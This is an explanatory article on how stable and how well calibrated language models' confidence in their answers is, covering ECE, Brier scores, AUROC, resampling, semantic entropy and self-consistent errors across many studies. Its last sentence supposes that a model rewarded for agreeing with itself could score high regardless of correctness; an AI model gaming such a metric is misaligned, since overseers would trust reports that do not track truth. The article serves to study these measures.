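# Stable and fragile confidence in AI answers

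## What it means for a confident answer to be stable

When a large language model answers a question, users can also ask how sure it is. The reply, a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly certain", is the model's stated confidence. For example, a model might answer two factual questions and state 95% confidence in each answer. If a tester then asks each question in ten other wordings that mean the same thing, the model might give the same answer to the first question all ten times but change its answer to the second in six of the ten, even though its stated confidence was the same for both.

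Stability is the degree to which an answer stays the same under changes of this kind, called perturbations. A perturbation is a small change to the wording, the sampling, the surrounding text or the model itself that should not affect the correct answer. The flip rate is the share of perturbed runs in which the answer differs from the original, so the two answers above have flip rates of 0 and 0.6. Stability matters to the overseer, the person or system that decides whether to act on an answer, because the overseer normally sees the answer once and in one wording. A low flip rate is sometimes a sign that an answer is true, but a model can repeat a false answer just as consistently as a true one, so predicting whether an answer will change is a different task from predicting whether it is wrong.

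### From scores to an answer

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes the steps. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the book's example, the vocabulary has four words and the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which softmax converts to 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and computes new scores for the next position.

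Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, here "all". Random sampling picks each token in proportion to its probability, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. Most systems sample after dividing every logit by a number called the temperature and then applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 44% to 59%, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 95%, and a temperature of 10 lowers it to 27%. The logits are the same in every case, so how often repeated answers agree depends partly on a setting the operator chose.

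When a model writes "95%" as its stated confidence, it generates those tokens the same way it generates the answer. The number is not a readout of the probability that the softmax assigned to the answer.

Perturbations can enter at five places, one of which is sampling. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding produces the same string whenever the model and context are identical, but real servers only approximate this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran every task five times, with the temperature at zero on all models that let the user set it, and still found systems that solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Computers round when they add, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with factors such as how many requests the server is handling. A difference in the last decimal place can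 decide between two nearly tied tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the chosen token.

The tester in the opening example changed the wording. Context is the rest of the model's input, such as a misleading passage or a user's objection to the previous answer. Changes to wording or context alter only the input and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on its way to the logits. The weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, stay the same. Researchers can also perturb the internal state by nudging the activations directly, without changing the text. Finally, further training can change the weights, and so can rounding them to save memory.

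Answers given with equal confidence can differ in stability. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the softmax puts 95% on one of them. The logit margin, which is the gap between their logits, is then about 2.9. A rewording that shifts the margin by 4 towards the less likely answer will make that answer the more likely one, but a shift of 1 will not. The 95% determines the margin but not how far a given rewording will move it, which is why *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) also uses a robust margin, the smallest margin anywhere within a set distance of the input.

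### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

Three measures dominate the literature on confidence, and one invented example can illustrate all of them. In this example, a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence on 60 of them and gets 51 right (85%). It states 70% confidence on the other 40 and gets 30 right (75%).

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers: of the answers at 90%, nine in ten should be right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

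ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, but the gaps do not cancel because the formula takes their absolute values. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus this figure, here 0.92, so that higher is better.

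The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one. The hundred answers score about 0.16, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. On the sixty questions where that chance was 85%, stating 85% would have lowered the average penalty from 0.1375 to 0.1275. The score is the sum of a calibration part, here 0.007, and a part that measures how mixed right and wrong answers remain at the same level of confidence, here 0.15.

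Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. The example has 81 right and 19 wrong answers, which make 1,539 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 510 pairs and the lower in 270, and the other 759 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An overseer could do little with so weak a ranking, even though an ECE of 0.08 looks respectable. In the extreme case, a model that states 80% confidence for every answer and is right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

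The same separation appears in real systems. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not noticeably on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agreement between repeated runs stayed low throughout. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, so a few failures could change the AUROC substantially, which makes the trend there less reliable than the one on GAIA's 165 tasks.

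### Why calibration leaves stability open

Each of these measures uses only one confidence value and one outcome per question, so it doesn't reflect how the model would have answered if the question had been worded differently. If a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 95 are right, its ECE is zero whether rewording the questions would change all of the answers or none of them.

A stricter test is to reword the questions and check calibration again. If the model again states 95% throughout and again gets 95 of 100 right, and each question has only one correct answer, then the rewording can have changed at most ten answers, the five that were wrong before and the five that are wrong now. Calibration that holds up under rewording therefore limits the average flip rate, and the limit is tight at high confidence. At 70% confidence, the limit is sixty changes in a hundred. Even the tight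 limit doesn't show whether the same few questions flip every time or different ones do. Morosini and colleagues describe calibration as a property of a distribution, and an overseer with a single answer at 95% cannot tell from calibration whether that answer is fragile.

Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. In the chapter *The Weight of Arguments* of his *Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) separated the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance of evidence for and against it, from its weight, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates this with two coins, one that someone has seen land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one they know nothing about. A 50% probability of heads is reasonable for both, but the next toss should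 change it more for the untested coin. If every possible bias is considered equally likely at the start, one head raises the probability from 50% to 67% for the untested coin, but only to about 50.5% for a coin that has landed heads exactly fifty times in a hundred. Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, based an account of chance on this resistance to change. The encyclopedia notes that the difference in resilience does not by itself justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, since the probability of winning is the same. Keynes likewise denied that an argument of high weight is "more likely to be right", and was unsure whether weight had much practical significance. The parallel with language models is also limited, because a toss is evidence that should change an opinion about an untested coin, whereas rewording a question adds no evidence about the answer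 and should not affect confidence in it.

### Four cases

Stability and correctness can combine in four ways. The table gives invented counts for a hundred answers. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the original answer, before any perturbation.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70 | 10 |
| Unstable | 10 | 10 |

An overseer who acts only on the 80 stable answers will be right on 70 of them, or 87.5%, against 80% for one who acts on every answer. Stability therefore carries some information about truth in this example, but half of the 20 errors are stable. More testing of the same kind will not expose these errors, which are called self-consistent errors when a model repeats them in every sample. Ten of the 20 unstable answers are right, so an overseer who holds back all 20 will check ten answers that needed no correction. Whether that is worthwhile depends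 on how much harm acting on a wrong answer would do. The split between stable and unstable answers perfectly predicts which answers will change, because the two groups are defined that way.

When runs disagree, some of the answers must be wrong. The unstable question in the opening example got eleven answers: the original, four that matched it and six that did not. If the original is right, six of the eleven are wrong, and if it is wrong, at least five are. The stable question got eleven identical answers, which are either all right or all wrong.

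Current measures of reliability can blur the distinction between a stable answer and a good one. Rabanser and colleagues score outcome consistency by taking the success rate p over repeated runs of each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging the results across tasks. With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, even if it fails in five different ways. Their score for prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If a rewording turned ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score would still be 1, although at least twenty answers had changed. Both scores are sensible ways to track performance, but neither measures the flip rate, which is how often answers change.

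Calling an answer stable is also incomplete without saying which changes it is stable under. In the same study, most models scored near the ceiling both when the researchers made tools fail at random and when they changed the format of the returned data. Yet the models differed substantially in how well they withstood simple rewordings of the instructions. The failures and format changes covered only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice, so the high scores may overstate the models' robustness. Even so, the contrast shows that stability under one kind of change does not guarantee stability under another.

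The number of trials also matters. If a quarter of all possible rewordings would change an answer, ten rewordings picked at random would still all leave it unchanged about 6% of the time. Ten unchanged answers are therefore good evidence that rewording rarely changes the answer, but not that it never does. They are also no evidence about what happens when a user objects.

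## Stated confidence and how it changes with the way it is asked for

Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. Many request the answer and a number together. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, first got an answer, then asked in a second prompt how likely that answer was to be correct. In some versions the model had to choose among thirteen phrases, which the researchers converted to numbers, such as 50% for "about even", 70% for "likely" and 95% for "almost certain".

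Models also hedge in ordinary sentences, with phrases such as "I think". In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether such phrases have a consistent meaning, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence with a hedge, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the model's internal confidence as the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares to give each hedge a value. On new questions from the same dataset, this value differed from the internal confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and on other datasets by 0.12 to 0.29. The order of the hedges, from weak to strong, looked fairly consistent across datasets, but mostly because the researchers had counted "no hedge" as one of them. Without it, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from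 0.88 to 0.27, so a reader can learn something from whether a model hedges but little more from its choice of hedge.

Instead of asking the model how confident it is, someone with access to the logits can compute the probability of the answer's tokens, usually as a geometric mean so that long answers do not score lower just for being long. This measures how likely the model is to write a particular string, not how likely the string is to be true. If a model splits evenly between "NYC" and "New York City", neither string can get more than half, however well the model has learned the fact. Certainty also varies with the type of token. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), digits and symbols had higher average certainty than words that carry meaning, and the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than its first piece. A method called P(True) combines the two approaches by asking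 the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and reading the probability of the token "True".

### How well the number tracks accuracy

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word-for-word recall of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last at 0.367. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these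 figures do not measure calibration alone. Models also erred in different directions, with Claude Opus 4.6 understating its confidence on all four kinds of question.

Three other studies show how much the meaning of a stated confidence level depends on the model and the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question answering by AI agents. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) covers naming the person who wrote a story, paper, comment or review. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to forecast its success on open conjectures in geometric analysis before it attempted them.

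| Model | Task | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Question answering with buried evidence, answers stated at 90% or more | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Naming an author | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Naming an author | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Naming an author | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming an author | 43% | 5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open conjectures | 61.7% | 10.3% |

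Badly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. Among the 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues counted, the model solved 4 of the 17 that it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The model had also picked the problems itself, choosing ones it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. When Claude Opus 5.5 stated at least 25% confidence in an author's identity, it named the right author 76% of the time, compared with 17% overall.

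Ranking answers by stated confidence fails when nearly all the confidence levels are the same. GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers at 60% confidence or more in the buried-evidence condition, and 118 of them were at 90% or more. An overseer who accepted only those 118 would have held back the other five, four of which were wrong, but would still have accepted 22 wrong answers.

### Testing the number with reworded prompts and different answers

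Xia and colleagues used a simulation to show that a confidence score can do well on calibration and AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. They generated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and gave every answer a confidence that depended only on how hard the question was. This score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They therefore proposed three further tests and applied them to ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on four sets of factual questions. The 11 models they tested came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT-4o families, and all are older than the ones in the table above.

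Their robustness test rewords the instruction and leaves the question alone. Ten prompts ask for the answer in slightly different ways, such as "Answer the question with minimal words". The model decodes greedily, and a judge model, GPT-4o, picks out the prompts whose answer means the same as the answer to the default prompt. The score is

robustness = 1 − average over questions of (standard deviation of confidence across the prompts that gave the same answer)

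The stability test measures how much the model's confidence score varies when the prompt stays the same. The model samples ten answers at a temperature of 0.7, and the judge groups them by meaning. The stability score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence within the largest group.

The sensitivity test uses the same samples to check whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. It groups answers by meaning, takes the average gap in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, and compares it with the average gap inside the largest group. Suppose eight answers mean "Paris" and each get a confidence of 0.9, while two mean "Lyon" and each get 0.5. The gap between the groups is 0.4, the gap inside the larger one is 0, and the sensitivity is 0.4.

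Stated confidence scored 0.98 or higher on robustness and stability on every dataset, but its sensitivity averaged only 0.06, against 0.23 for P(True). Low sensitivity could be harmless, because some different answers are equally wrong. To check this, Xia and colleagues separated pairs of answers that were both right or both wrong from pairs with one right and one wrong. The sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.084 for the first group and 0.089 for the second, while that of P(True) rose from 0.231 to 0.347. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend far more on the question than on the answer.

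Kim and Kang reached a similar result with a different method. They placed an answer in the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. The model gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 22% of the pairs it gave the correct answer less. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, switching between two accepted forms of the same correct answer changed the probability by 0.114. When a model had answered a question wrong, it also gave its own wrong answer slightly more confidence than another model's.

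### What 0.986 and 0.913 measure

In an appendix, *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports that the robustness of stated confidence averages 0.986 when the prompt for the answer changes and 0.913 when the prompt for the confidence changes. Robustness here is 1 minus the standard deviation of stated confidence, so the average spread is about 1 percentage point in the first case and 9 in the second.

The test's design nearly guarantees the higher figure. The test keeps only prompts that led to the same answer, and the request for confidence does not change, so the model gets almost the same text each time it states its confidence. The filter also drops prompts that changed the answer, which were about 36% of the prompts on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts.

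For the lower figure, Xia and colleagues used seven requests for confidence. These varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", or offered the thirteen phrases as a plain or a lettered list. This test is more relevant to stated confidence because it varies the request for confidence itself. However, part of the spread may come from the conversion table. A model that always chose the top of the scale would get 1.00 from the five numerical prompts and 0.95 from the two lists, a spread of 0.02.

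Both figures look better than they are, because a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so robustness cannot fall below 0.5. An average can also hide extreme cases. An average spread of 0.014 could come from a small variation on every question, or from swings between 0 and 100% on fewer than 3% of them. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters showed such a swing when asked which element has the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers to all ten answer prompts, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times.

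Stated confidence can be stable but poorly calibrated. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer has a robustness of 1, whatever its accuracy. On PopQA, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61.

### Stated confidence and internal probability

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared each rating with the softmax probability of the chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, which means one measure accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Averages over whole tasks and models had a higher correlation, 0.48, which can make the agreement look stronger than it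 is for any single answer.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel in which many different internal probabilities come out as the same 8 or 10. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, had a worse expected calibration error (ECE) than the base models they came from (0.29 against 0.19). Praise for an earlier answer, harsh criticism and an irrelevant remark about a toaster all raised the stated number and weakened its link with the internal probability. Telling the model to report its internal probabilities did not significantly help. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* that hostile inputs can also distort stated confidence.

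Internal probability also varies with the text before the answer, so it is not a fixed standard. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, giving 20 combinations. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. After a bare question, token probability averaged 0.15 and had an AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.73 and had an AUROC of 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so on average it distinguished right from wrong answers better than token probability did after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. Which of the two measures did better depended on the context in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported.

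Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short guess. This is likely because a model often starts a full sentence after a bare question, which makes any short answer improbable, whether right or wrong. When the models had to choose a lettered option, ECE changed little for four of the five. The prompt alone therefore probably does not explain the weak correlation that Zhang and colleagues found on fixed options.

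Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token probability. The right-hand column gives their evidence. "Gap" means the difference in ECE between the two measures.

| What to report | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer | Token probability was 0.19 higher for answers generated under the scoring prompt than for answers from another prompt |
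| That the score and the mark refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the gap by up to 0.22 |
| The full text before the answer when reading token probability | Moved the gap by 0.29 |
| How token probabilities are combined | Moved the gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| The rule for marking answers right | Moved the gap by 0.18 after a bare question, 0.005 after the original prompt |
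| AUROC as well as ECE | Which measure has the better ECE depends on the model's accuracy |
| The method and bins for ECE | Moved the gap by at most 0.03 |
| Confidence intervals for the gap | Five of 13 apparent changes in the better AUROC lacked support |
| The source and exact wording of any supplied answer | Another accepted form moved stated confidence by 0.11 |

### What a stated number can tell an overseer

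An overseer with a record of past answers can estimate how often answers with a given stated confidence are correct. When GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% confidence in the buried-evidence condition, it was right about 81% of the time. The record has to come from the same model, prompt and kind of task, since a correction learned on one task can be far off on another. If the stated confidence levels are also spread out, the overseer can use them to decide which answers to check first. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano and found that weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 73% to 78%. They advise against using stated confidence for fine-grained decisions when the values cluster near the top of the scale. They also suggest flagging an answer or sampling more when stated confidence is high but internal probability is low.

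Without such a record, a single "95%" cannot support the claim that the answer has a 95% chance of being right. It is also a poor guide for choosing between two answers to the same question, because the number changes so little when the answer changes. The robustness scores don't show whether a high number predicts that an answer will stay the same after rewording, because they leave out every answer that changed.

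## Asking the same question many times

An overseer can test whether an answer is stable by asking the same question again, in the same words, and seeing whether the answer changes. This is called resampling, and it requires neither stated confidence nor access to the model's logits. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Developers first used repeated samples to raise accuracy, by returning the majority answer instead of relying on one sample. Many now also treat a large majority as a sign that the answer is right.

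### From repeated answers to a score

Because "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, over meanings instead of strings. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The researchers used ten, at a temperature of 1.
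2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which GPT-3.5 judged.
3. Estimate the probability p of each group and compute the semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, over all the groups.

The standard version computes p from the token probabilities of the answers in the group. A discrete version uses the share of samples in the group, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well.

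Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The majority share is 0.7, and the discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If the three minority answers had all been Sydney, the majority share would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61. Entropy ranges from 0 when all ten answers match to 2.30 when all ten differ. For the actual answers, the flip rate depends on which answer the overseer originally saw. It is 0.3 for Canberra and 0.8 for Sydney.

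The result depends on how well the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB's digital service was launched, and it sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date. The method counted these as different answers, although the difference probably did not matter. They split long texts into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

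Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The researchers designed it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one sample and a similar but incorrect one in the next. Their definition excludes answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data, but their evaluation still counted those answers as misses, so 0.79 is probably an underestimate of how well the method detects confabulations.

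### How many samples are enough

If an answer has a flip rate of p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest flip rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence:

highest flip rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples without a flip | Highest flip rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
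| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the answer never flips, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many samples, and reaching 1% takes about 300. A single flip in 30 samples raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%. A tester who wants only the average flip rate over a thousand questions needs just a few samples of each. For an agent, each sample is a run of the whole task, so 300 samples are expensive.

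Finding the majority answer takes fewer samples than ruling out rare flips. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

### Temperature and the Factual Robustness Score

These limits hold only for the temperature at which the tester drew the samples. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers whose logits are 2 apart. The more likely answer comes up 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.5. If the tester draws thirty samples, the chance that they all give that answer is about 2% at the higher temperature and 58% at the lower one.

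Average performance can hide changes in individual answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions with four recent open models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. However, some answers may still have become complete while others became incomplete, much as rewording questions can change which answers are correct without changing overall accuracy much.

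Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested individual facts by raising the temperature. They used five models and three question sets (SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), and withheld the source texts so that the models had to answer from memory. For each model and set, they picked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at a temperature of 0. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. A question's breaking temperature, t_b, is the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right.

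Their Factual Robustness Score combines t_b with H, the average entropy of the model's choice of tokens in the original answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H / (t_b + 1)

score = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

The exponent d sets how heavily the formula penalizes uncertainty. With d = 1, a fact with H = 0.1 that breaks at 1.2 has f = 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 / 2.2 = 1.93 and a score of 0.75. If it breaks at 0.4 instead, f is 1.19 and the score is 0.69.

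Entropy and breaking temperature had an average correlation of −0.48, so one accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other. For GPT-4o-mini the correlation was only −0.24. Fastowski and colleagues took this as a reason to include both in the score. The average scores were:

| Model | d = 1 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.86 | 0.74 |
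| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Larger models did better within each family, but the smaller Qwen model beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Numerical answers were the most robust and people's names the least, possibly because names usually take more tokens, which leaves more chances for error.

The formula gives most facts scores within a narrow range. A fact with zero entropy would score 0.67 even if it broke at once, and no fact that breaks by 2.0 can score more than 0.8. The researchers gave a score of 1 to every fact that had not broken by then, so no score falls between 0.8 and 1. Qwen2.5 14B can therefore average 0.935 only if at least two thirds of its facts never broke, and its average mostly reflects how many of them there were.

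Changing the temperature is also a limited perturbation. It rescales the logits but never changes their order, so it cannot show whether rewording the question would put a different answer on top. The breaking temperature depends partly on how many rivals an answer has. With a single rival, the leading answer would keep more than half the probability at any temperature, however small its margin.

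The study covered only answers that were right to begin with, which is its most important limit for an overseer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 1,000 wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. At a temperature of 0.5, 83% of the errors persisted in Mistral 7B and 87% in Qwen3 8B. At 0.7 the figures were 68% and 72%, and at 1.0 they were 44% and 50%. Resampling at 0.7 produced the correct answer only about 6% to 7% of the time.

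The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives the base version of Mistral 7B an accuracy of 52% overall but only 29% and 45% on the two question sets that make up the total. An overall accuracy can't be higher than both of its parts. The paper also has no matching test on right answers, so its results can't show whether wrong answers change sooner than right ones. The results do suggest that an answer staying the same through a moderate rise in temperature is weak evidence that it is true.

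### Wrong answers that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, based their main objection to resampling on errors that a model repeats. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more samples at 0.5. If the original answer was wrong and every sample meant the same thing, they labelled it a self-consistent error. They labelled all other errors inconsistent.

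Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased across nine Qwen and Llama models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters and were tested on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the errors.

To see which methods could detect each kind of error, the researchers built two test sets with the same number of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent ones. They compared semantic entropy with token probability, P(True) and a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right. The table gives each method's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

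| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes on the model and a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The definition of these errors makes such low scores almost unavoidable. If every error has an entropy of 0, a right answer can at best tie with it. Suppose 80% of right answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 20% vary a little. The ties count as half and the varying answers count as zero, because their entropy is higher than that of the errors, so the AUROC is 0.40. The drop in the other methods' scores is more informative, because none of them compares repeated samples. It suggests that self-consistent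 errors also resemble right answers in their probabilities and, to a lesser extent, in the model's activations.

Self-consistency is a matter of degree. Fifteen matching samples are compatible with an answer that changes up to 18% of the time, and an answer that changes 5% of the time would pass the test almost half the time. Some self-consistent errors would probably have varied at a higher temperature or in a longer run.

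Semantic entropy also does poorly on questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average, but the difference was too small to detect them reliably.

### Results on newer models

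Resampling can look very reliable in a small test. For *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast for the total playing time of a season in each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered each question in five separate conversations in a row, and the engineer did this twice. Variation between the five answers explained 94% of the variation in their average accuracy, while the models' stated confidence did not predict accuracy.

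Much of that correlation is probably built into the measures. Accuracy was measured by how close a number was to the true one, so if four answers are right and one is 30% too low, the wrong answer both lowers the average accuracy and increases the variation. Some answers were also consistently too high, which made them look more reliable than they were. In one case, four repeats could have missed the only wildly wrong answer in the set.

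Ding used harder questions and far more samples. Fifty-three people on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. A few of the official answers may be incorrect, and the participants wrote their own prompts. However, in a repeat on 48 questions with one fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did, and the two models were equally accurate.

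Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern in a smaller check with ten samples per question. It reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high self-consistency score therefore doesn't give the probability that an answer is right, and a model rewarded for agreeing with itself could score high whether or not its answers were correct.

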